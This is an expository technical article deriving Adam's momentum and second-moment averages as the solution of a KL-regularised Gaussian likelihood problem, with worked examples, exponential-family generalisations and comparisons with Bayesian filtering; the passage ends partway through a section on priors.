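# Adaptive optimisers as approximate Bayesian filtering: the Gaussian-likelihood and KL-regularised objective behind optimiser updates

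## Background: noisy gradients, Adam, and Bayesian updating

Adaptive optimisers train neural networks by giving each weight its own step size, based on the recent history of that weight's gradients. The best known is Adam, short for adaptive moment estimation, which uses two running averages, one of gradients and one of squared gradients (Kingma and Ba, 2014). Orvieto and Gower showed in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) that the same averages also solve a statistical problem, which is to update the estimated mean and variance of a drifting quantity from one noisy observation per step, without moving too far from the previous estimate. Bayesian filtering is a family of methods for problems of this kind, such as tracking an aircraft from unreliable measurements. How far Adam is a Bayesian filter depends on details that require some vocabulary from optimisation and probability.

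### Losses, batches and running averages

Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. The loss depends on the network's weights, and a large model has billions of them. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so moving each weight slightly in the opposite direction lowers the loss. The learning rate $\alpha$ controls the size of these steps.

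Computing this gradient over all the data before every step would waste computation. On a highly redundant dataset, the gradient over the first half of the data is almost identical to the gradient over the second half, so the optimiser can update after the first half, or much sooner (Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, 2012, *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*). In practice the optimiser draws a random batch of examples and uses the gradient of the loss on that batch, the stochastic gradient $g$, which varies from batch to batch. In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) assume that the expected value of $g$ equals the full gradient and that the variance of each coordinate stays below some bound $\sigma_i^2$, which falls to $\sigma_i^2/n$ when a batch averages $n$ independent draws. (They concede that a fixed bound may be unrealistic.) Under these assumptions, halving the typical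 size of the noise requires a batch four times as large.

Averaging over time is cheaper, since the old gradients cost nothing more to reuse. A running average with decay rate $\beta$ mixes its own past value with the newest gradient:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t$$

Unrolling the recursion shows that the gradient from $k$ steps ago has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$. The average therefore has a memory of roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, which is ten for $\beta = 0.9$ and a thousand for $\beta = 0.999$. Raising $\beta$ removes more noise but also makes the average more out of date, because the network's parameters change at every step and older gradients were computed at earlier values.

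### Five update rules in one notation

The optimisers below all treat each weight separately, so one coordinate is enough to define them. Let $w_t$ be a single weight after step $t$ and $g_t$ its stochastic gradient. Two running averages, both starting at zero, supply everything else:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

| Optimiser | Stored per weight | Step |
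|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | $m$ | $w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\, m_t$ |
| RMSprop | $v$ | $w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t/(\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon)$ |
| Adam | $m$ and $v$ | $w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\, \hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon)$ |
| AdamW | $m$ and $v$ | $w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\, \hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon) - \alpha c\, w_{t-1}$ |
| Signum | $m$ | $w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(m_t)$ |

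SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and $m$ is its momentum. The small constant $\varepsilon$ (Kingma and Ba suggest $10^{-8}$) keeps the denominator away from zero. The hats mark a correction for initialisation at zero, and $c$ is a weight-decay coefficient.

RMSprop comes from a 2012 lecture by Hinton and colleagues, and their reason for it also helps explain Adam. Gradients differ enormously in size between weights, which makes it hard to choose a single learning rate. An older method, rprop, avoided this problem by using only the gradient's sign, but that fails with small batches. Suppose a weight's gradient is +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The gradients cancel, so the weight should stay roughly where it is, but a sign rule moves it nine steps one way and only one step back. RMSprop instead divides each gradient by $\sqrt{v}$, which changes slowly between batches. The long-run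 mean square here is 0.09, so if $v$ is near that value, $\sqrt{v}$ is about 0.3. The nine small gradients then give steps of about 1/3 each, and the large one gives a step of about 3 in the opposite direction, so the steps roughly cancel.

Adam also uses an averaged gradient in the numerator. Kingma and Ba recommend $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves the ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ unchanged, and its magnitude seldom goes far above one, so $\alpha$ roughly limits how far a weight moves in one step. The average $v$ is taken over squared gradients without subtracting the mean, so a constant nonzero gradient has zero variance but a positive $v$, equal to its square.

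Signum is closely related to Adam. Bernstein and colleagues observed that shrinking both of Adam's decay rates to zero turns its step into $g/\sqrt{g^2}$, which is the sign of the gradient. Signum averages the gradients first and then takes the sign. In the ten-batch example, a long average leaves $m$ close to zero. Signum still takes a full step of size $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of $m$, whereas Adam divides the small $m$ by 0.3 and barely moves.

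The hats matter mostly at the beginning. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) works through the simplest case, a gradient with constant value $b$. Starting from zero, the averages come to $m_t = (1-\beta_1^t)b$ and $v_t = (1-\beta_2^t)b^2$, both too small, and dividing by the factors in brackets recovers $b$ and $b^2$ from the very first step:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

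Without bias correction, and with the default decay rates, the first step would divide $0.1b$ by $\sqrt{0.001}\,b$, making it about 3.2 times the intended size. In Orvieto and Gower's language-model runs, however, final performance was almost the same with and without the correction.

AdamW changes how Adam shrinks the weights. A common way to keep weights small is to add a penalty proportional to their squares to the loss (L2 regularisation). In plain SGD, this is equivalent to multiplying each weight by a number slightly below one at every step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) pointed out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the two are not equivalent in Adam, because the penalty's gradient enters $m$ and $v$ with the loss gradient and is then divided by $\sqrt{v}$. Weights with large gradients are therefore regularised less. AdamW keeps the penalty out of the averages and shrinks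 the weights directly, which cut test error on image-recognition tasks by 15% relative to Adam with L2 regularisation.

As of late 2026, Adam is still widely used, both alone and alongside Muon. Ye's textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says that AdamW had become the default in many deep-learning frameworks by that year. The main optimiser used alongside it, and partly in place of it, is Muon, which updates weight matrices by replacing the momentum matrix with a nearly orthogonal one, and which also has a statistical interpretation. *MuonIO* (2026) lists Moonlight and Kimi K2 among the large models trained with Muon. Muon is usually combined with AdamW, with each updating different parameters. In *ArchSpace* (November 2026), AdamW with decay rates 0.9 and 0.95 updates the input embeddings, the output head and the scalar, vector and convolution parameters, while Muon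 updates the remaining matrices, with its updates scaled to roughly AdamW's size. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (November 2026) splits the parameters in much the same way, as does the Portuguese language-model project behind *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026). That project adopted the combination after a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, in which the gradient's size fluctuated less from step to step than with AdamW alone. *AF-Muon* (2026) proposes a way to remove AdamW from the combination, and describes the reference Muon recipe as still a hybrid.

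### Likelihood, prior and KL divergence

A Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ has the density

$$p(x \mid \mu, \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ fixed, this gives the relative plausibility of different observations. With $x$ fixed, the same formula is the likelihood of different parameters. Taking the negative logarithm turns it into something to minimise:

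$$-\log p(x \mid \mu, \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term keeps the variance from growing without limit, and the second grows as the observation moves away from the mean. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of both terms over all observations. Ye gives the textbook case of fitting a line to points with independent Gaussian noise, where maximum likelihood is the same as ordinary least squares.

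The method fails with a single observation. The best mean is the observation itself, so the squared term vanishes, and the remaining logarithm falls to minus infinity as the variance goes to zero. An optimiser that receives one gradient per step has this problem, so it needs some way to retain information from earlier gradients.

Bayesian inference does that with a prior, a distribution $p(\theta)$ over the unknown $\theta$ before the new observation. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution after it:

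$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the value of $\theta$ at which the posterior peaks, or equivalently the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood minus the log of the prior. For instance, a zero-mean Gaussian prior on a network's weights adds a squared penalty to the loss, which is L2 regularisation. Because the MAP estimate is a single point, it discards the width of the posterior, which determines how much weight a filter gives the next observation.

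A penalty on the distance between two distributions is another way to hold on to the past. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over $P$ of the log-ratio of the two densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \int p(x) \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, dx$$

It is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For two one-dimensional Gaussians the integral has a closed form:

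$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m_0,\sigma_0^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(m_1,\sigma_1^2)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(m_0-m_1)^2}{\sigma_1^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2}\right]$$

KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance. Between Gaussians with mean zero and variances 1 and 4, it is about 0.32 with the narrow one first and 0.81 with the wide one first. Any objective that contains a KL term must therefore specify the order. The objective from which Orvieto and Gower derive Adam's averages puts the old estimate first.

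### Filtering a quantity that moves

Filtering is repeated Bayesian inference about a quantity that may change between observations. In each round, the filter first predicts, widening its distribution to allow for change since the last observation, and then updates that distribution with the new observation using Bayes' rule. The resulting posterior is the starting point for the next round.

In the one-dimensional Kalman filter everything is Gaussian and the arithmetic fits on one line. Suppose that after the last round the unknown number has mean $\mu$ and variance $s$. If it has since moved by a random amount with mean zero and variance $q$ (the process noise), the prediction keeps the mean and raises the variance to $P = s + q$. An observation $y$ then arrives with noise variance $r$, and the update is

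$$K = \frac{P}{P+r}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K(y-\mu), \qquad s_{\text{new}} = (1-K)P$$

If a prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and an observation of 2 has noise variance 1, the gain $K$ is 1/2, so the posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2. The posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and the observation because the two are equally reliable.

Loshchilov and Hutter write the same step in another form when they summarise Laurence Aitchison's filtering theory of optimisers. The new mean equals the old mean plus the posterior variance times the gradient of the log-likelihood. In the example, that gradient is 2 at the old mean and the posterior variance is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the new mean is $0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$. This form resembles an optimiser update, with the posterior variance in place of the learning rate.

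The later gains depend on the process noise $q$. If the unknown never moves, $q = 0$, the following gains are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, and the estimate is a plain average that gives old and new data equal weight. If $q = 1/2$, the variance returns to 1 before every observation and the gain stays at 1/2. Each new mean is half the old mean plus half the observation, which is a running average with $\beta = 1/2$. In general, a Kalman filter whose gain has converged to a constant $K$ is a running average with $\beta = 1 - K$. Adam's usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ would be the right choice for a gradient whose true value takes a random walk with a variance per step of one ninetieth of the noise variance, though whether real gradients behave like that is an empirical question.

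### Two separate questions

How the running averages arise is a separate question from why an optimiser built on them trains networks well, though the two are easy to confuse. We can answer the first with algebra, by writing down an objective, setting its derivatives to zero and checking whether the solution gives Adam's formulas.

The second needs experiments, and the update rules suggest why a derivation might fall short. SGD with momentum, Signum and Adam can all use the same $m$, so a derivation of $m$ alone applies equally to all three, even though their results differ widely. When Orvieto and Gower trained language models with 160 million parameters and tuned each optimiser carefully, Adam reached a validation perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) of 21.86, Signum 23.23, and SGD with momentum 53.62, or 37.76 with a cap on the size of the gradient. Deriving $v$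 as well accounts for the average that Signum lacks, but it doesn't explain why the step should be $m$ divided by the square root of $v$. Orvieto and Gower list this among the limitations of their own result.

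## The objective and its stationarity conditions

The estimation problem behind Adam's averages concerns one coordinate of the gradient at a time. Before a new batch arrives, the optimiser holds a Gaussian description of that coordinate, with mean $m_{\text{old}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{old}}$. It then observes a single stochastic gradient $g$. Orvieto and Gower take as the new description the pair $(m, \sigma^2)$, with $\sigma^2 > 0$, that minimises

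$$J(m,\sigma^2) = -\log \mathcal N(g \mid m, \sigma^2) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m_{\text{old}}, \sigma^2_{\text{old}})\,\|\,\mathcal N(m, \sigma^2)\big)$$

The positive KL weight $\lambda$ sets how much the old description counts relative to the new gradient. It is related to the decay rate $\beta$ by $\lambda = \beta/(1-\beta)$, or $\beta = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so $\beta = 0.9$ means $\lambda = 9$ and $\beta = 0.95$ means $\lambda = 19$. The only unknowns in the problem are the mean and variance of the gradient; the network's weights, the loss and the learning rate don't appear in it.

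Papers define $\lambda$ in different ways, so it is easy to invert the formula by mistake. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Orvieto and Gower multiply the KL term by $1/\lambda$ and obtain $\beta = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so their $\lambda$ is the reciprocal of the one used here. The first version stated a relation between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ that doesn't follow from its own formula, so the later version is the better reference. Parshakova, Gower and Orenstein (2026), in *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening*, write the KL weight as $\beta/(1-\beta)$. Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026), in *ZEMA*, use $1/\lambda$ when they restate the Gaussian problem and $\lambda$ in a related problem of their own.

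### What each term rewards

The first term, $\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + (g-m)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, is small when the new distribution makes the observed gradient likely. Minimising this term alone would drive the variance to zero, as maximum likelihood does with any single observation.

The second term rewards staying close to the old distribution. With the Gaussian formula for the KL divergence, it is

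$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}{\sigma^2} + \frac{(m-m_{\text{old}})^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 + \log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}\right]$$

Moving the mean adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance divided by the *new* variance. If the mean stays fixed, changing the variance in either direction also adds a penalty, about $0.153\lambda$ for halving it and $0.097\lambda$ for doubling it. As $\sigma^2$ approaches zero, the ratio $\sigma^2_{\text{old}}/\sigma^2$ grows much faster than the logarithms fall, so the variance can no longer collapse to zero.

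Parshakova and colleagues justify the penalty by assuming that the distribution of gradients changes slowly as the weights change, so past estimates remain informative. Up to a constant, the penalty is also the negative logarithm of a particular prior over $(m, \sigma^2)$, but deriving the solution below requires only calculus.

### Solving for the mean and the variance

The mean appears in two places in $J$, once in each term, and both times over $\sigma^2$. The first stationarity condition is therefore

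$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m} = -\frac{g-m}{\sigma^2} + \lambda\,\frac{m-m_{\text{old}}}{\sigma^2} = 0$$

Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ removes the variance altogether:

$$\begin{aligned}
(m - g) + \lambda(m - m_{\text{old}}) &= 0\\
(1+\lambda)\,m &= \lambda\, m_{\text{old}} + g\\
m &= \beta\, m_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\, g
\end{aligned}$$

This is the momentum average. It does not depend on the variance, because the likelihood and the penalty divide their squared distances by the same $\sigma^2$.

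For the second condition, treat $\sigma^2$ as a single variable and differentiate with respect to it:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(g-m)^2}{2\sigma^4} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{old}} + (m-m_{\text{old}})^2}{\sigma^4}\right] = 0$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^4$ and collecting the variance on the left gives

$$\begin{aligned}
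(1+\lambda)\,\sigma^2 &= (g-m)^2 + \lambda\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,(m-m_{\text{old}})^2\\
\sigma^2 &= \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)(g-m)^2 + \beta\,(m-m_{\text{old}})^2
\end{aligned}$$

The right-hand side still contains the new mean. From the first condition, $g - m = \beta(g-m_{\text{old}})$ and $m - m_{\text{old}} = (1-\beta)(g-m_{\text{old}})$. Substituting both,

$$\begin{aligned}
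\sigma^2 &= \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}} + \big[(1-\beta)\beta^2 + \beta(1-\beta)^2\big](g-m_{\text{old}})^2\\
&= \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}} + \beta(1-\beta)(g-m_{\text{old}})^2
\end{aligned}$$

since the bracket factors as $\beta(1-\beta)[\beta + (1-\beta)]$.

Zero derivatives could in principle mark a maximum or a saddle point. Parshakova and colleagues rule this out by completing the square. If $m^*$ and $\sigma^{2*}$ denote the solution just found, the whole objective can take the form

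$$J(m,\sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m^*,\sigma^{2*})\,\|\,\mathcal N(m,\sigma^2)\big) + \text{constant}$$

The divergence vanishes only at that solution, which is therefore the unique global minimum, provided that $\sigma^2_{\text{old}}$ is positive.

The same paper solves the problem for the whole gradient vector with a full covariance matrix. The mean update doesn't change, and the squared deviation becomes the outer product of the deviation vector with itself. For a model with 124 million parameters, the full covariance matrix would have about 15 quadrillion entries. If the covariance must be diagonal, the best diagonal matrix is the diagonal of the full solution, and each entry follows the formula above. Fitting each coordinate separately therefore gives the same answer as fitting one diagonal Gaussian to the entire gradient.

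### Where the extra β comes from

The formula gives the newest squared deviation a weight of $\beta(1-\beta)$, rather than the $1-\beta$ of an ordinary running average, because the variance is taken around the new mean. This mean lies a fraction $1-\beta$ of the way from $m_{\text{old}}$ to $g$. Its distance from $g$ is $\beta$ times the gap $g-m_{\text{old}}$, which contributes $(1-\beta)\beta^2$ to the weight. The old distribution is off-centre by $1-\beta$ times the gap, which contributes $\beta(1-\beta)^2$. The two contributions sum to $\beta(1-\beta)$.

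The two updates can also be derived without calculus, because minimising $J$ amounts to fitting one Gaussian to a mixture in which a share $\beta$ follows the old Gaussian and the remaining share $1-\beta$ sits exactly at $g$. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ equals the average of $-\log q$ over draws from $P$, plus a constant that doesn't depend on $Q$, so dividing $J$ by $1+\lambda$ gives the average negative log-likelihood over this mixture, again up to a constant. The fitted Gaussian takes the mixture's mean and variance, which are therefore the two updates. The mean is $\beta m_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)g$. The variance is the average variance within the two groups, $\beta\sigma^2_{\text{old}}$, plus the variance between their means, $\beta(1-\beta)(g-m_{\text{old}})^2$.

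The factor has a small effect in practice, reducing the new term by 10% for $\beta = 0.9$ and 5% for $\beta = 0.95$. Orvieto and Gower write the variance estimate as $\beta$ times a running average of the squared deviations $(g - m_{\text{old}})^2$. The factor slightly overcorrects for the noise in $m_{\text{old}}$. Suppose that the gradients are independent, with a constant mean and noise variance $\tau^2$. In the long run the old mean has variance $\tau^2(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, so the expected squared deviation is $2\tau^2/(1+\beta)$, slightly more than $\tau^2$. Multiplying by $\beta$ makes it slightly less than $\tau^2$. At $\beta = 0.9$, the long-run estimate averages $0.947\tau^2$ with the extra factor and $1.053\tau^2$ without it.

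What the extra factor does exactly is make the squares add up. Adding the squared mean to the variance and expanding gives

$$\begin{aligned}
m^2 + \sigma^2 &= \big[\beta m_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)g\big]^2 + \beta(1-\beta)(g - m_{\text{old}})^2 + \beta\sigma^2_{\text{old}}\\
&= \beta\big(m_{\text{old}}^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{old}}\big) + (1-\beta)\,g^2
\end{aligned}$$

The cross terms $\pm 2\beta(1-\beta)m_{\text{old}}\,g$ cancel. The coefficient of $m_{\text{old}}^2$ is $\beta^2 + \beta(1-\beta) = \beta$, and that of $g^2$ is $(1-\beta)^2 + \beta(1-\beta) = 1-\beta$. So $m^2 + \sigma^2$ follows exactly the same recursion as Adam's second-moment average $v$, and the two stay equal if they start equal. The cross terms would not cancel if the squared deviation had a weight of $1-\beta$. The identity also requires the same $\beta$ in both averages, but Adam's default settings use different values.

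### One step in numbers

Suppose $m_{\text{old}} = 0.5$, $\sigma^2_{\text{old}} = 1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and the new gradient is $g = 2$. The deviation from the old mean is 1.5, and its square is 2.25.

$$\begin{aligned}
m &= 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.65\\
\sigma^2 &= 0.9 \times 1 + 0.09 \times 2.25 = 1.1025\\
v &= 0.65^2 + 1.1025 = 1.525
\end{aligned}$$

The old second moment was $0.5^2 + 1 = 1.25$, and averaging directly also gives $0.9 \times 1.25 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.525$. Leaving out the extra $\beta$ would give a variance of 1.125 and a total of 1.5475, which does not match Adam's running average of squared gradients.

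The step lowers the objective from 2.044 to 1.907. At the old estimate, the whole value comes from the likelihood term. At the new estimate, the likelihood term is 1.794 and the penalty (nine times a KL divergence of about 0.0125) is 0.113. The variance rose because the gradient was far enough from the old mean. In general, it rises when the squared deviation from that mean exceeds $\sigma^2_{\text{old}}/\beta$, which for $\beta = 0.9$ means a distance of more than about 1.05 old standard deviations.

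### Reversing the KL divergence

The derivation depends on having the old distribution first. With the new one first, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}} + \frac{(m-m_{\text{old}})^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}\right]$$

The shift in the mean is now divided by the old variance, while the likelihood still divides by the new one. The cancellation that produced momentum fails, and the two stationarity conditions become

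$$m = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}\, g + \lambda\sigma^2\, m_{\text{old}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{old}} + \lambda\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}\,\sigma^4 - (\lambda-1)\,\sigma^2 - (g-m)^2 = 0$$

Each equation contains the other's unknown, so the optimiser would have to solve them together at every step. The weight on the new gradient now depends on the new variance, and hence on $g$, so it is no longer a constant $1-\beta$. In the same example, the solution is $m \approx 0.640$ and $\sigma^2 \approx 1.079$, which makes $m^2 + \sigma^2$ about 1.489, against 1.525 for the running average. The variance rises less than before partly because the penalties for doubling and halving it have swapped, and are now $0.153\lambda$ and $0.097\lambda$ respectively.

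For an ordinary gradient like this one, the two orders give nearly the same result, but they differ much more for an outlier. With $g = 10$, the original objective gives a mean of 1.45 and a variance of 9.02, whereas the reversed one gives about 0.79 and 3.55. For any $\lambda \ge 1$, the reversed conditions imply that the mean can't move by more than $\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}/\lambda}$ in one step, which is 1/3 in this example, however large the gradient. The reversed objective thus has something like gradient clipping built in, which could well be useful, but it doesn't give Adam's averages. Deriving those requires specifying the order of the divergence as well as keeping the new estimate close to the old one.

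The order of the arguments in the KL divergence doesn't matter if the variance is fixed at its old value, because both penalties then reduce to $\lambda(m-m_{\text{old}})^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and give ordinary momentum. The order matters only when the variance is updated too, which is also when the second average appears.

### Exponential families

Running averages come out of this objective for many distributions besides the Gaussian. An exponential family is a set of distributions that share the form

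$$p_\theta(x) = h(x)\exp\big(\langle \theta, T(x)\rangle - A(\theta)\big)$$

Here $T(x)$ is a list of sufficient statistics, the only functions of the data that matter for estimating $\theta$. The natural parameters $\theta$ multiply those statistics, and $A(\theta)$ makes the total probability equal one. For a Gaussian with both parameters free, $T(x) = (x, x^2)$ and $\theta = (m/\sigma^2,\, -1/(2\sigma^2))$. The expected values of the statistics, called the mean parameters $\mu$, describe the same distribution in other coordinates. For the Gaussian they are $(m,\; m^2+\sigma^2)$, the pair of averages that Adam stores.

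The derivation takes three steps. First, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to $\theta$ is the expected statistic minus the observed one, $\mu - T(g)$, a standard result that *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives as a proposition. Second, as *Homeomorphic-Invariance of EM* (2020) explains, the KL divergence within an exponential family is the gap between $A$ and its tangent (a Bregman divergence). With the old distribution first,

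$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = A(\theta) - A(\theta_{\text{old}}) - \langle \mu_{\text{old}},\, \theta - \theta_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

and because the derivative of $A$ is $\mu$, the gradient of this divergence is $\mu - \mu_{\text{old}}$. Third, put the two together and set the result to zero:

$$\mu - T(g) + \lambda(\mu - \mu_{\text{old}}) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu = \beta\,\mu_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,T(g)$$

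The function $A$ is convex, so this stationary point is a minimum. The solution is a running average of the sufficient statistics, so the choice of family determines which averages the optimiser keeps.

| Distribution assumed for the gradient | Sufficient statistics | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance fixed | $g$ | $m$, as in momentum |
| Gaussian, mean fixed at zero | $g^2$ | $v$, as in RMSprop |
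| Gaussian, mean and variance free | $g$ and $g^2$ | $m$ and $v$ with one shared $\beta$ |
| Laplace, centred at zero | $\lvert g\rvert$ | average absolute gradient |

The second row has no extra $\beta$ because a mean fixed at zero can't move towards the new gradient. It gives the same $v$ as the third row, so we can't tell from $v$ alone which model produced it. In the numerical example, a zero-mean model would go from 1.25 to 1.525 and treat all of the 1.525 as variance, while the two-parameter model splits it into 1.1025 of variance and 0.4225 of squared mean. Parshakova and colleagues note more generally that fitting a zero-mean model to gradients with a nonzero mean mixes the mean into the estimated spread.

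The last row uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The objective gives no reason to prefer either. Getting squared gradients requires choosing a family with squares among its statistics, and the derivation then returns their running average. The derivation is therefore a weaker argument for $v$ than it may first appear, though it still ties together the weights, the shared decay rate and the relation between $v$ and the variance.

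However, the averages don't require real gradients to be Gaussian. *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling* (2018) states that the expected negative log-likelihood is lowest where the model's mean statistics equal those of the data, even when the data come from outside the model's family. Minimising $J$ therefore finds the Gaussian with the same first and second moments as the gradients, whatever the shape of their true distribution. This holds for the mixed population described earlier, which is not Gaussian because it adds a spike at $g$ to a Gaussian. The shape would matter if a step used the fitted distribution to calculate, for instance, the probability that the gradient is positive.

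Replacing the mixture with a Gaussian at every step also loses nothing over time. The update is linear in $\mu$, so $t$ steps give the same result as fitting one Gaussian to the entire history, with weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$ on the gradient from $k$ steps ago and the remaining weight $\beta^t$ on the initial estimate. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) describes ordinary maximum likelihood in the same terms, as matching the model's average statistics to the averages in the data. The KL penalty adds exponential weighting and lets the optimiser discard each gradient after using it.

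The same textbook cites the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Informally, the theorem is that among distributions whose range of possible values doesn't depend on the parameters, only exponential families have a number of sufficient statistics that stays fixed as data arrives. An optimiser that stores two numbers per weight needs a fixed-size summary like this. A Student-t distribution with unknown centre, a common model for heavy-tailed noise, isn't an exponential family, so no fixed set of running averages would reproduce its fit exactly.

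Statisticians use the same device well away from optimisers. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) studies models with hidden variables and a version of expectation–maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden variables and refitting the parameters. The exponential-family form reduces its recursion over whole functions of the parameters to

$$s_k = s_{k-1} + \gamma_k\,(S_k - s_{k-1})$$

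where $S_k$ is the newest vector of statistics. Setting $\gamma_k = 1-\beta$ makes this the update above. The paper also recalls when refitting has a unique answer: in a regular family, the averaged statistics must lie strictly inside the region that such averages can reach. For a Gaussian, the edge of that region is $v = m^2$, or zero variance. A single gradient contributes the point $(g, g^2)$, which is on the edge, and this is the collapse of single-observation maximum likelihood seen from another angle. Mixing in an old estimate with positive variance pulls the average back inside.

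Dadsetan and colleagues apply the recipe to a quantity other than the gradient itself. Their optimiser, ZEMA, first uses the spread of gradients within the current batch to estimate the probability $p$ that a coordinate's true gradient is positive. It then smooths these probabilities over time. With $q$ as the old smoothed probability, the new one is the $r$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(p)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(r)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(q)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(r)\big)$$

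where $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$ of yes. Its mean parameter is the probability itself, so the solution is $r = \beta q + (1-\beta)p$.

They also solve the problem with both divergences reversed. The solution is still a weighted average with the same $\beta$, but of the log-odds, $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$, which are the natural parameter of this family. The two kinds of average differ most for confident batches. With $q = 0.5$, $p = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.9$, averaging probabilities gives 0.549 and averaging log-odds gives 0.613. As $p$ approaches 1, its log-odds go to infinity, so a single batch would outweigh any amount of history.

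The same rule holds across exponential families. The solution averages mean parameters when the fitted distribution is the second argument of every divergence, and natural parameters when it is the first. The reversed Gaussian problem mixes the two cases. A single gradient has zero variance and therefore no finite natural parameters, so only the penalty can be reversed. The likelihood term then acts on the mean parameters and the penalty on the natural parameters, which couples the equations for $m$ and $\sigma^2$.

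## In what sense the update is Bayesian

Orvieto and Gower describe the objective $J$ both as regularised maximum likelihood and as online variational inference. Parshakova and colleagues show that its solution is also a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. These are three different procedures, and people also use "Bayesian" to mean a fourth, computing the whole posterior. The four compare as follows for the gradient problem, where the unknowns are $m$ and $\sigma^2$.

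| Procedure | What it computes | Does minimising $J$ qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised maximum likelihood | The pair $(m,\sigma^2)$ with the lowest negative log-likelihood plus penalty | Yes, for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1 |
| MAP estimation | The peak of the posterior density over $(m,\sigma^2)$ | Yes, if the penalty corresponds to a proper prior |
| Full posterior updating | The whole posterior density | No, but the solution and $\beta$ together determine that density |
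| Variational inference | The distribution in a chosen family that best approximates the posterior | No |

### The penalty as a prior

The Normal-Inverse-Wishart distribution is the standard prior for a Gaussian whose mean and covariance are both unknown. It first draws the covariance from an inverse-Wishart distribution, then draws the mean from a Gaussian whose spread depends on that covariance. For a single coordinate,

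$$p(\sigma^2) \propto (\sigma^2)^{-(\nu+2)/2}\, e^{-\Psi/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad m \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal N\!\left(m_{\text{old}},\, \sigma^2/\kappa\right)$$

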